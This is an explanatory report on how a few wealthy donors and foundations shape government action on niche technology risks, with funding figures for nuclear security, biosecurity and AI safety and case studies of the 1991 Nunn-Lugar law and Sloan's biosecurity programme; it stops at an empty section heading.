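# How wealthy donors affect which technology risks governments act on

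## Why some technology risks depend on a few donors

Governments get much of what they know about the dangers of new technology from academics, think tanks and advocacy groups. These outsiders study how a nuclear war might start or how an engineered virus might spread, draft rules, and brief the officials and legislators who could adopt them. Companies, unions, professional bodies and dues-paying members have a reason to fund such work on drug prices or road building. But for nuclear security, the worst biological risks and the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), much of the money comes from a handful of rich individuals and the foundations they created.

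A donor's money can lead to a public programme that continues without the donor. It can also make the issue look like the donor's personal cause, which gives officials a reason to avoid it.

A *patron* is a donor, or a foundation built on one fortune, that supplies a large share of the money for work on an issue. A *niche technology risk* is a possible harm from a technology that few voters, firms or officials press government to address. The harm may be large or small, and government may spend heavily on the technology itself. For example, *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) compares about $63.4 billion a year of US government nuclear spending with about $47 million a year of private giving on nuclear issues.

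The *government agenda* is the short list of problems that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. *State capacity* is the staff, budget, legal powers and knowledge of its own that a government can use to address a problem. A government can easily have one without the other. For example, a legislature can hold a week of hearings on laboratory accidents even though no agency has the authority to inspect a laboratory. An agency can also employ excellent inspectors while ministers pay no attention to the problem they work on.

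### Why the people at risk do not organise

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would harm nearly everyone, but the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group's large size weakens its voice in politics. A rule that makes the world safer benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about, and one person's contribution will almost never decide whether the rule passes, so a self-interested person leaves the work to others. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calculates that someone who acts alone for a group of ten identical members keeps a tenth of the benefit, while someone who does so for a group of a million keeps a millionth.

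Suppose a laboratory safety rule is worth $1 billion to the people it protects, and a campaign to pass it costs $5 million. If ten insurers shared that benefit equally, each would gain $100 million, and any one of them could profitably fund the campaign alone. If 100 million people shared it, each would gain $10. Nobody will spend $5 million to gain $10, and few will send even $5, because so small a contribution wouldn't change the outcome. If the rule also costs three companies $100 million each, its net benefit is still $700 million, but only those companies have a reason to hire lobbyists.

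Olson argued that large groups sometimes organise because of *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations in the United States deduct their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay. Medical and legal associations offer journals, certification and referrals. A group worried about pandemics or AI has few such incentives to offer. According to Olson, consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly stay unorganised, even though they know who they are. The people threatened by a technology risk are harder to organise, because many of them live in other countries or do not exist yet, and there are no victims to form an association until the first disaster happens.

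Olson's theory allows for patrons. When one party wants a common good much more than the rest, it may pay for some of it alone, and the others, who benefit anyway, then have no reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and had in mind the larger members of military alliances and cartels. A billionaire who pays for most of the research on a risk looks similar, but gets no more of the resulting safety than anyone else. Conviction therefore explains the gift better than self-interest does, especially since giving away $10 million barely affects a billionaire's comfort. The theory is good at predicting who will not pay, but much weaker at predicting which causes will attract the few people rich enough to pay regardless. Chance probably plays a large part in which risks find a patron.

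### Walker's surveys of interest groups

By 1980 Washington nevertheless had plenty of groups working for broad causes, and the political scientist Jack Walker wanted to know how they were funded. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker 1983) reported a postal survey of national membership associations concerned with public policy. The questionnaire went to 913 groups from a Washington directory, and 564 of them, or 62%, returned usable answers. (The article gives 64.8%, which does not match its counts.) A second round followed in 1985, and the data from both are archived as *Activities and Maintenance Strategies of Interest Groups in the United States*.

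Outside money helped start 89% of citizen groups, which anyone may join whatever their occupation, compared with 34% of groups whose members came from profit-making business. Individuals were the most willing to risk money on a new group. Of the groups that reported support from individuals, 42% had received it as start-up money with no other type of patron involved, compared with 16% for foundations and 13% for government agencies, which preferred to wait until a group had a record.

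Citizen groups continued to rely on outside donors. In 1980 they drew 47% of their revenue from dues, publications and conferences, and 43% from gifts and grants by people and institutions outside the membership, while business groups drew 89% from their members and 3% from outsiders. Walker concluded that if all patronage vanished, the only groups left would be unstable protest movements that last as long as their followers stay angry, and associations of small, close-knit trades, professions or communities that can fund themselves.

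People can reasonably disagree about how much Walker's numbers prove. Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, surveyed the founders of public interest groups and rejected any strong version of the argument. They found that patrons prompted many of the groups, but that independent founders set up most of them, often in reaction to a particular event. A related article, *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), used answers from 60 founders and listed more active patrons as one cause of the growth in groups, alongside lower start-up costs, rising affluence and education, and rapid social change. These findings are compatible with Walker's because groups very often take a patron's money early, but less often begin as a patron's idea. The founders' own accounts mostly contradict the claim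 that every funded group is its donor's creation.

Walker's sample included only groups that existed in 1980, so it missed those that had already failed for lack of a patron. It also left out non-profits without members, such as university research centres and public interest law firms. Much of the work on nuclear, biological and AI risks happens in organisations like these. They have no membership dues to fall back on, so the 43% figure is more likely to understate than overstate their dependence on outside money.

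### How a proposal reaches the agenda

A paid staff still has to get officials to listen, and Signé (2026) observes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that officials face far more problems than they have attention for. The usual account of how a problem gets through comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it as three separate streams: problems competing for notice, proposals that specialists develop, and political conditions. In the laboratory safety example, a small institute spends eight years refining a draft rule that would license the riskiest experiments, and no one in power reads it. Then a virus escapes from a laboratory and sickens forty people, which puts the *problem* on the front page. The *proposal* already exists, with costs and legal wording. The *politics*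 also suit it, because a new health minister wants an early success and the opposition cannot defend doing nothing. This opens a *policy window* of a few months, in which a bill can pass that could not have passed the year before. Someone who has spent years on the subject, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has to bring the draft to the minister and present it as the answer to the accident. Without a draft, the ministry would have needed a year to write one, by which time a bank failure might have taken the accident's place in the news.

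In this example, the donor paid eight salaries during the eight years when the work had no audience, which neither voters nor firms had any motive to fund. The donor did not cause the accident or choose the minister. But Kingdon's scheme is more useful for describing such events than for predicting them, because a policy window is easy to identify after a law has passed. DeLeo and colleagues also acknowledge the complaint that researchers apply the scheme loosely and disagree about what its central terms mean.

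### What US law lets a donor pay for

Under US tax and election law, how donors may use their money depends on which of five main vehicles they choose. A *private foundation* is a charity usually funded by one person or family. A *public charity* has broader support; most think tanks and universities are public charities. Both are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. A *501(c)(4) group* is a non-profit for "social welfare" that may be openly political. Donors can also work through an ordinary *company*, often a limited liability company, or give to a *super PAC*, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

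| Vehicle | Lobbying | Elections | Tax and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | In effect none; a penalty tax applies | No support for or opposition to any candidate | Gifts deductible; must publish its grants |
| Public charity | Allowed up to a limit | No support for or opposition to any candidate | Gifts deductible; donors' names usually private |
| 501(c)(4) group | No limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, if it is not the group's main activity | Gifts not deductible; donors' names usually private |
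| Company | No limit | A corporation may not give to federal candidates but may spend independently and give to super PACs | No deduction for lobbying or political spending; need not publish its grants |
| Super PAC | Not its function | No limit on independent spending | Gifts not deductible; must report donors |

The law tightly limits how much public charities can spend on lobbying. Under the spending test that most of them can choose, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of a charity's budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A think tank with a budget of $5 million may therefore spend $400,000, or 8%, on lobbying.

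The tax code limits how much charities can lobby, but it defines lobbying as attempts to influence legislation, either by approaching legislators directly or by urging the public to do so. The definition does not cover advice to an agency that is writing a regulation, or a balanced study that reaches a conclusion about a bill. A foundation may also give general support to a charity that lobbies, provided it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. The rules therefore allow charities to do much of the work that influences policy on technology risks, because so much of that work consists of studies and technical advice.

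Tax rules discourage donors from funding political work. Toma points out that many private donors want a tax deduction, which lobbying and gifts to political committees do not earn. As a result, nuclear policy had plenty of research but very little political work. After more than 15 years in peace and security philanthropy, Toma could name only two nuclear-focused groups that did sustained political work, the Ploughshares Fund and the Council for a Livable World. In 2020 the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin alone spent $12.8 million on lobbying over defence in general, about as much as the largest philanthropic funders of nuclear work were giving per year for all purposes.

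### How much money there is, and whose

No single dataset tracks funding across the four fields. Some figures count grants paid and others count money promised, and what belongs in each field is a matter of judgement, so the comparison is reliable only for orders of magnitude and rough shares.

**Nuclear security.** Toma's total of $47 million a year comes from a database kept by the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of grantmakers, and the research organisation Candid. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation gave about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32% of that total. MacArthur estimated its own share at around 45%. The estimates probably differ because MacArthur counted philanthropic money for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues, principally in the United States, while the database covers private nuclear grants more widely. MacArthur's estimate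 implies a total of about $33 million a year, so the figures agree if about $14 million of the database's yearly total went to recipients outside the narrower group. The choice of years could also matter, because MacArthur's giving included a large, time-limited commitment to one nuclear project. Neither source reconciles the numbers, so they support only a range of about a third to just under half. Both figures describe the field before MacArthur withdrew. Toma expected total funding of about $42 million a year afterwards, assuming that a newcomer, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, would contribute about $10 million.

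How much biosecurity funding relies on a few donors depends almost entirely on how broadly biosecurity is defined. Rough estimates put all private giving against infectious disease outbreaks at about $1 billion a year in the early 2020s, with the Wellcome Trust supplying about a third and the Gates Foundation not much less. Most of that money pays for vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on pathogens. About 4% of the total, or $40 million to $50 million, was aimed at the worst cases, such as engineered pandemics. More than half of this smaller amount came from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes grants for protective masks for essential workers, ultraviolet light that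 disinfects shared rooms, genetic sequencing to detect unknown pathogens, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Biosecurity's main philanthropic funders have changed before. GiveWell's *Biosecurity* (2014), a short survey by a charity evaluator, reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent $44 million on the field between 2000 and 2010 and then ended its programme. GiveWell knew of one remaining philanthropic funder with a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million in 2011. The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, though less than a tenth of this went to programmes devoted solely to it. Coefficient Giving's funding for the field has since grown quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $30 million for 2024, $65 million for 2025 and more than $150 million for the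 first part of 2026.

Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%, of the roughly $566 million in AI safety funding for 2025 listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund compiled and which is current to 1 November. Some of the bulletin's figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The $409 million also includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field is $351 million, and using it instead lowers the share only to 69%. The total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

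For 2026 the expected total is about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much, and Coefficient's $1 billion would be 54% of it. The next largest sum is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. The donor base has broadened less than these figures suggest. An earlier version of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, said that apart from the OpenAI Foundation the big funders had all been in the field a long time. AI's fame had not yet brought in much safety money from newly persuaded donors.

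The ClimateWorks Foundation, which tracks climate giving, estimated that foundations and individuals gave between $9 billion and $16 billion towards cutting emissions in 2023. The biggest single pledge, Jeff Bezos's $10 billion over the decade to 2030, averages $1 billion a year, or about a tenth of even the low estimate, and part of it goes to nature conservation. Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Hewlett, Packard and IKEA foundations are among the many other donors with large climate programmes.

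| Field | Private giving per year | Largest funder's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | $47 million (2014–2020 data) | MacArthur, 32% to 45% |
| Biosecurity, broadly | about $1 billion (early 2020s) | Wellcome, about a third |
| Worst-case biological risks | $40–50 million (early 2020s) | Coefficient, over half |
| AI safety | $566 million (2025) | Coefficient, about 70% |
| Climate (cutting emissions) | $9–16 billion (2023) | about a tenth at most |

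Olson's argument explains much of the contrast. Makers of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are few enough, and gain enough from climate policy, to lobby for it themselves. Voters and mass-membership organisations also support it. If the largest climate donor left, research and campaigns would be lost, but climate would remain a political issue.

### Measuring dependence on the largest funder

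A single number can express how far a field leans on a few givers. Economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure concentration among the firms in a market, and it works equally well for donors. Write each funder's share of the money as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The index runs from near 0, for many small donors, to 1, for a single donor. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration.

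Suppose ten funders each give $10 million to a field, for a total budget of $100 million. Each funder's share is 0.1, and the index, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.10. If one funder leaves, the other nine can replace the lost $10 million by giving 11% more each, and the index rises only to 0.11.

Now suppose one funder gives $60 million and four others give $10 million each. The index is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, the same as for a field with two and a half equal funders. If the largest funder leaves, the field loses $60 million. To restore the budget, the remaining four would each have to give two and a half times as much as before, and few foundations can do that within a year. Yet the index falls from 0.40 to 0.25, because the remaining funders all give the same amount. A fall in the index is good news only when it comes from new money, so the index should always be read together with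 total funding.

By Manifund's figures, the concentration index for AI safety was about 0.54 in 2025, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders. The sums expected for 2026 would lower it to about 0.33, equivalent to three. Total funding is also rising, so the improvement is real. This report does not have the full list of funders' shares for nuclear security, but MacArthur's share alone contributed 0.10 to the index by Toma's numbers and 0.20 by the foundation's own. A funder providing a tenth of climate money contributes 0.01.

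These calculations treat each organisation as a separate source of money, which is not quite accurate. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round in 2026. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had previously financed that grantmaker alone. By contrast, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, or about a fifth of what Coefficient gave that year across all causes. Counting fortunes instead of organisations would change the index somewhat, but the public figures do not show by how much.

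A figure for a whole field can also hide how much individual groups depend on a few donors. Toma mapped nuclear grants and found that MacArthur supported some of the largest organisations, which had other backers, and also a number that had few major funders. A think tank with one donor has an index of 1, however many foundations support its field.

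## Paying for expertise before a crisis: Soviet weapons in 1991 and anthrax in 2001

During the 1980s, a few US foundations paid for research on how the United States and the Soviet Union could avoid a nuclear war. When the Soviet Union began to collapse in 1991, some of those researchers had a plan for securing its nuclear weapons. Within weeks of seeing the plan, Congress passed a similar law, named Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors. The law is probably the best case for paying experts before a crisis.

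In Kingdon's account, someone needs to have a proposal ready before a policy window opens and bring it to the people in power. A donor can pay for both. Grants cover the salaries of specialists at universities and think tanks, often for years, and fund meetings where the specialists get to know legislators. When a crisis comes, someone both groups trust brings them together. Without that person, a good proposal may go unread because the specialists who wrote it don't know any senators.

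Since the shock would have come anyway, it is hard to say how much of the result the donors deserve credit for.

### Carnegie and MacArthur's grants before the Soviet collapse

The Carnegie Corporation of New York is a grantmaking foundation that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie set up in 1911. David Hamburg, a psychiatrist, became its president in 1982 and started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983. The foundation's own history, *Investments in Nuclear Security*, describes grants for arms control work, contacts between Americans and Soviets, and US institutions in the field. The foundation wanted to revive the academic study of international security, which meant paying for a good deal of scholarship with no immediate use.

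Foundations also paid to bring experts and policymakers together. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review of memoirs, foundation documents and academic histories, gives several examples. Carnegie and a smaller funder, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, supported a series of dinners in Washington where their grantees discussed long-term security with officials from Congress and the executive branch. Carnegie and MacArthur supported week-long seminars for legislators and scholars, which the former senator Dick Clark ran at the Aspen Institute. All three foundations backed a group of US and Soviet scientists who worked out arms control options for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

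MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between December 1984 and December 1989. The last was worth $5 million over five years. According to a casebook on foundations that Soskis quotes, it paid for much of the research on the idea of *cooperative security*, under which the two superpowers would work together to reduce their arsenals and be open about how they secured them. Brookings formed a consortium with research centres at Harvard and Stanford and with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Corporation. John Steinbruner led the work at Brookings, Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford.

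In 1991 Carter and his Harvard colleagues wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what might happen to about 27,000 nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. They thought secession and civil disorder could defeat the Soviet system for controlling the weapons, and recommended that the US government pay to help keep them safe. Carter later recalled, "We had the study but not yet the audience of people in power".

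The foundations' total spending up to this point is unclear. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports making more than 620 grants, totalling about $180 million, to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983, but gives no separate total for the years up to 1991. Accounts also differ on who paid for the Harvard study. A National Defense University case study names only Carnegie, while Soskis credits both Carnegie and MacArthur with funding the task force that produced it.

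### The twelve days between failure and passage

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. Shortly afterwards Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, attended an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest. Another participant invited him to Moscow, where he met Gorbachev. Nunn came home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviet authorities keep control of their nuclear weapons.

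Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House, wanted to send humanitarian aid. The two men merged their ideas into a $1 billion package and added it to the $291 billion defence bill while negotiators were reconciling the House and Senate versions. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* reported that the timing was terrible, because the economy was weak and Harris Wofford had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by stressing problems at home. Conservative Republicans attacked the plan, and Democratic leaders were accusing President George H. W. Bush of caring too much about foreign affairs. Bush's administration would say only that it had "no objection". Nunn withdrew the package on 13 November.

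Six days later Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to a meeting with Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. (Participants disagree about whether they met in Nunn's office or Lugar's.) Carter summarised the Harvard study. The senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, and Carter stayed afterwards with three of the aides to draft a bill.

On 21 November, Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators to breakfast, where Carter gave his briefing again. Nunn and Lugar later wrote that once their colleagues knew Carter's analysis, they agreed that the danger mattered far more than the unpopularity of aid to the Soviet Union. The group settled on a proposal, and Nunn and Lugar argued for it in the *Washington Post* the next day.

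The Senate approved their amendment 86 to 8 on 25 November, twelve days after Nunn had given up on the earlier package. Carter and Perry's memoir dates the vote to 28 November, but the Senate's official list gives 25 November. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly.

Histories of the law often give different figures for the money because the sum changed as the bill moved through Congress. The amendment allowed Bush to spend up to $500 million to secure and destroy weapons. A few hours later, senators voted 87 to 7 for another $200 million to fly in food and medicine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*. Negotiators from the two chambers then cut both amounts, as the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves Soviet Aid Package* reported. The final text, U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation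 Act of 1991* (1991), authorised up to $400 million for the weapons and up to $100 million for the airlift. Bush signed it on 12 December. Both sums were limits on what he could transfer from existing defence accounts, so Congress voted no new money.

### Would Congress have acted without the foundations?

A donor's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the donor's money (the *counterfactual*). Carnegie's history says the Harvard study "led to" the law. Soskis is more cautious, even though his report appears on the website of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which has an interest in whether grants like these work.

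Soskis points out that the failed Nunn-Aspin package offers a rough control for judging the effect of Carter's briefings. The same Congress considered two similar proposals from the same senator within two weeks, and the first failed before the briefings while the second passed after them. Soskis writes that several senators changed their votes, but Nunn had pulled the first package from the bill, so the evidence of a change comes from senators' statements rather than a comparison of two roll calls.

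Carter's briefing was one difference between the two attempts, but the proposal itself had also changed a great deal. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), the Florida Republican Connie Mack explained that the sponsors had dropped humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and arms workers. They had also halved the cost, and Bush could not spend any money until he certified that the recipients had committed to a list of conditions. A senator could easily have opposed the first plan and supported the second without learning anything from Carter.

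Nunn had also gained a Republican partner, Lugar. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, told the Senate that bipartisan sponsorship was critical to the amendment's adoption. It is unclear whether the foundations helped create this partnership. Richard Combs, one of the aides who drafted the bill, recalled that Carter's briefing impressed Lugar, who then agreed to help revive the plan. If so, the partnership resulted partly from the meeting that Hamburg arranged. But Lugar recalled that he was already following the issue and approached Nunn himself.

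Soviet officials also pressed the senators. Sara Kutchesfahani, whose 2010 doctoral thesis Soskis draws on heavily, found that four Soviet visitors came to Washington between late October and 15 November to ask for help with storing and dismantling weapons. One of them, deputy minister Viktor Mikhailov, put the request to a group of senators who followed arms control. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican in that group, told the Senate that the visitors had made a "very, very compelling case", and he didn't mention Harvard. An American arms control expert told Kutchesfahani that none of this would have happened without Russian involvement.

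The visits alone don't explain the reversal very well, because they began about three weeks before Nunn had to withdraw his first package. They also had some connection to the foundations' work, since two of the visitors, Sergey Rogov and Andrey Kokoshin, came from a Moscow institute that took part in the Carnegie-funded consortium. The sources do not show when the institute joined.

A change in the White House's position is a weaker explanation, because that position had barely changed since the first attempt. The *Los Angeles Times* did report that Bush's team supported the new version after showing little interest in the old one. But on the Senate floor, the Republican leader, Bob Dole, said he was not certain of the administration's position, and Nunn said that officials had "no opposition" but had not offered support.

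The most serious problem for Carnegie's claim is that the senators already had the idea. Nunn had wanted a programme of this kind since his trip to Moscow, and Combs wrote only that the study "reinforced" his conviction. Nunn and the Harvard project clearly influenced each other. A US official who had worked with Carter at Harvard told Kutchesfahani that Nunn's interest had sped up the project and sharpened its focus, and that Carter did not go to the meeting to sell any particular programme.

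But the foundations may have helped shape Nunn's views. Carter and Perry wrote that they had often met both senators at Carnegie-sponsored meetings over the years. The invitation to Moscow came at an Aspen Institute conference, and Carnegie and MacArthur regularly supported Aspen's seminars for legislators. This gradual education of a few senators may have been the most valuable thing the foundations paid for. Its effect is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can say what Nunn would have believed in 1991 without it.

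#### What the study contributed to the law

Soskis left open how much of the Harvard study ended up in the legislation, and the congressional documents partly answer this. When Nunn introduced the amendment, he listed three dangers from the study's conclusions: that the weapons might be divided among new political authorities in an unsafe or destabilising way, that someone might seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons or components might spread from Soviet territory around the world. The findings at the start of the law list the same three dangers in nearly the same words.

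The conditions came from senators. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, suggested that recipients should have to help the United States verify the destruction of weapons. Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming worried that American money would free Soviet money for new weapons, and his questions led Nunn to tighten a clause against replacing the old ones. The final law also directed the president to encourage repayment in oil, minerals or other goods where he thought it appropriate. The Harvard team therefore supplied the analysis of the problem and at least some of the solution, while senators set terms that their colleagues could accept. Since Carter helped to draft the bill, the matching language is good evidence that he influenced the text, but it doesn't show whether his analysis won any votes.

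Carnegie's role was almost invisible to the public. Nunn cited Harvard when he introduced the amendment, and neither he nor Lugar mentioned the foundation in their opening speeches. Senators who disliked the proposal could attack it as foreign aid, but had little opportunity to attack it as a rich New York foundation's project.

The evidence that the foundations mattered is strongest for their role in introducing people. One of Kutchesfahani's interviewees called Hamburg the "principal instigator" of the November meeting, and another stressed how much people trusted him. The former Harvard official thought that Congress might have had nothing to put in a bill without the study, and that the Harvard team could never have made law without the senators. The official also thought the two sides might never have connected without their earlier relationships. *Carter*, the U.S. Department of Defense's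 report of a ceremony for the programme's 25th anniversary, lists Jane Wales among those honoured. Wales had run Carnegie's grants in this field and funded the work of Carter, who was Secretary of Defense by the time of the ceremony.

Carnegie also helped after the vote by subsidising a trip to Russia and Ukraine in March 1992 for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators. Hamburg, Carter and Perry went with them. Afterwards the senators persuaded Congress to let the programme pay for converting arms factories, cleaning up military sites and housing former missile officers. Nunn and Aspin's original package had contained much the same list.

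#### Faster passage or passage at all

When Nunn withdrew the first package, he told reporters he would bring it back as separate legislation early in 1992 but feared election-year politics would kill it. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, told the Senate on 25 November that the next spending bill after the one under negotiation would probably not come until February. If the package had not passed in November, its supporters would therefore most likely have tried again a few months later, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and during a presidential campaign.

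Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. That seems right. The law probably passed sooner because of the foundations, but it is less certain that it would have failed without them.

Some invented numbers show how far apart those two claims can be. Suppose that without the foundations the bill had a 30% chance of passing in 1991 and, if it failed, a 60% chance of passing in 1992. Its chance of passing by the end of 1992 would then have been

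$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72.$$

Even if the foundations' work made passage in 1991 certain, it raised the chance of a law that year by 70 percentage points but the chance of a law by the end of 1992 by only 28. The first figure matters more if a few months were decisive, and the second matters more if the programme's value came mainly from its later years.

Passing the law early would matter most if the government used the extra months well. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the programme in July 1992. Its *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) reports that a shortage of funds had not been a problem, because officials had yet to tie most of the $400 million to specific projects. Passing the law in March 1992 instead might therefore have delayed the physical work by less than three months. But US officials had spent the first half of 1992 in unprecedented talks with their Russian counterparts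 and had already negotiated several agreements. They might have found it harder to start those talks without money to offer. The early start was worth something, but probably less than the rush in November 1991 suggests.

### Sloan's biosecurity programme and the anthrax letters

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had much less time to prepare. It started its biosecurity programme in 2000, and in autumn 2001, a few weeks after the 11 September attacks, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The foundation says it had spent $44.1 million on the programme by the time it ended in 2010. If it spent the money evenly, it had spent less than $9 million by the end of 2001.

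Sloan's early grants mostly went to helping people and organisations prepare. It paid to develop Ready.gov, the Department of Homeland Security's public information campaign on emergencies, and a similar campaign in New York. It funded training for police forces around the world through Interpol, and work with building engineers on better air filters for large buildings. It also supported a research group at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

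Other grants dealt with dangers from science itself. Sloan helped pay for the Fink Committee, a National Academies panel that described which kinds of experiments could be dangerous and what biologists' responsibilities were. Sloan also worked on mail-order DNA. Anyone can look up the genetic sequence of smallpox, and companies make DNA to order, so a careless company could sell a customer part of the virus.

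Sloan credits the programme with a very large effect. It says that the US government was not organised to deal with biosecurity in 2000, and that the programme drew attention to biological threats "to the extent that" federal biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000% by 2010, to over 21 times its earlier level.

The anthrax attack, rather than Sloan's grants, could explain why Congress spent so much more on biodefence after 2001. In GiveWell's interview notes, *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), Olsiewski, who directed the Sloan programme, gives her personal view that high public awareness after an attack encourages politicians to act, and that this pressure disappears when several years pass without another one. If she was right, Congress would have increased spending enormously even if Sloan had never made a grant.

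Yearly budget figures would help to show how much credit Sloan's grantees deserve for the rise in biodefence spending. If most of the rise came in the first budgets after the attack, it would be very hard to attribute to a programme that had barely begun. If spending was already climbing quickly before October 2001, or kept climbing for years as public fear faded, the grantees might deserve more credit. Sloan gives only the change between 2000 and 2010, which fits either pattern. The size of the rise also depends on whether the total includes programmes that only partly serve biodefence.

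Olsiewski claimed much less for the programme. She said that the government had developed guidance on the sale of potentially dangerous DNA "partly because of" Sloan's work, and that Sloan had helped to involve the FBI with synthetic biology and with amateurs who do biology at home. Sloan did no lobbying, and she said it influenced policy by informing the public and academics.

These smaller claims are easier to believe. Frightened legislators had plenty of reasons to buy vaccines and fund laboratories after the anthrax letters, but the letters contained a natural bacterium and gave the government no reason to monitor mail-order DNA. Somebody must already have been thinking about that problem, and Sloan was paying some of the people who were. The foundation is therefore more likely to have influenced what the government did about a few neglected problems than to have caused the surge in spending.

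Sloan also made most of its grants after the 2001 attacks, whereas Carnegie had been paying for nuclear research for eight years when the Soviet Union collapsed. Late grants can still be useful, because a government that has just multiplied its budget needs people who know the subject, and few civil servants in 2001 had spent their careers on biological attacks. But a donor should not claim that late grants caused the budget increase.

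### Dividing credit between a donor and a shock

Sloan's claim compares spending before the programme with spending at its end, so the difference also reflects everything else that happened in between. To isolate the donor's effect, one would have to compare spending after the attack with what it would have been after the same attack without the donor.

The invented figures below show annual government spending on a problem in each of four situations.

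| | No donor | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | $250 million | $260 million |
| Attack | $5,000 million | $5,300 million |

If a foundation starts work in the top left cell and finishes in the bottom right, spending rises by $5,050 million, or 2,020%. The attack alone would have raised spending to $5,000 million, so the foundation's effect is $300 million, or about 6% of the increase.

A donor who spent $4.4 million a year and caused 6 per cent of the rise, or $300 million a year in public money, would have done extraordinarily well. Donors can therefore justify a programme without claiming credit for the whole rise, but they need some evidence that it increased spending at all, and the size of the rise doesn't provide any.

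The figures also show why funding experts before a crisis is a gamble. In this example the donor's work adds $300 million a year if an attack happens and only $10 million if it doesn't. If the donor thinks there is a one in five chance of an attack during the programme, the expected gain is

$$0.2 \times 300 + 0.8 \times 10 = 68$$

million dollars a year. Most of that value comes from a scenario that the donor hopes will never occur. Four times out of five, the programme will end with little to show for it, and its critics will be able to say that it achieved almost nothing.

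Researchers cannot observe all four cells, so they have to infer the missing ones from fragmentary evidence, such as Nunn's stated plan to try again in 1992. There is more of this evidence than usual for Nunn-Lugar because Congress rejected one version and passed another within a fortnight. But most participants wrote their accounts after the programme had become famous, and Carnegie, Carter, Perry, Nunn and Lugar all had reason to remember the November briefings as decisive. The record of the Senate debate is less vulnerable to hindsight, and the Soviet visitors feature more prominently in it than in Carnegie's history.

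Credit is also easy to count twice. Suppose the law needed all of Nunn's persistence, Lugar's support, Carter's study and Hamburg's introductions. Each person could truthfully say there would have been no law without him. MacArthur could divide the $400 million by its $5 million grant and report that every dollar had produced $80. Carnegie could do the same with its own grants, and both would be claiming the same $400 million. The casebook that Soskis quotes credits the two foundations with shaping the research and helping to arrange the meeting, but calls a straight line from their grants to the law a "gross oversimplification".

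Nunn-Lugar is famous because it worked, so it is a poor guide to how often funding expertise before a crisis succeeds. Carnegie has made more than 620 nuclear grants since 1983, and many must have paid for careful proposals that no crisis ever made urgent. A foundation that wants to repeat the success should count those grants as part of the cost. If one such programme in ten leads to a law, the cost of that law includes the other nine.

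## How the main funder influences which risks are studied

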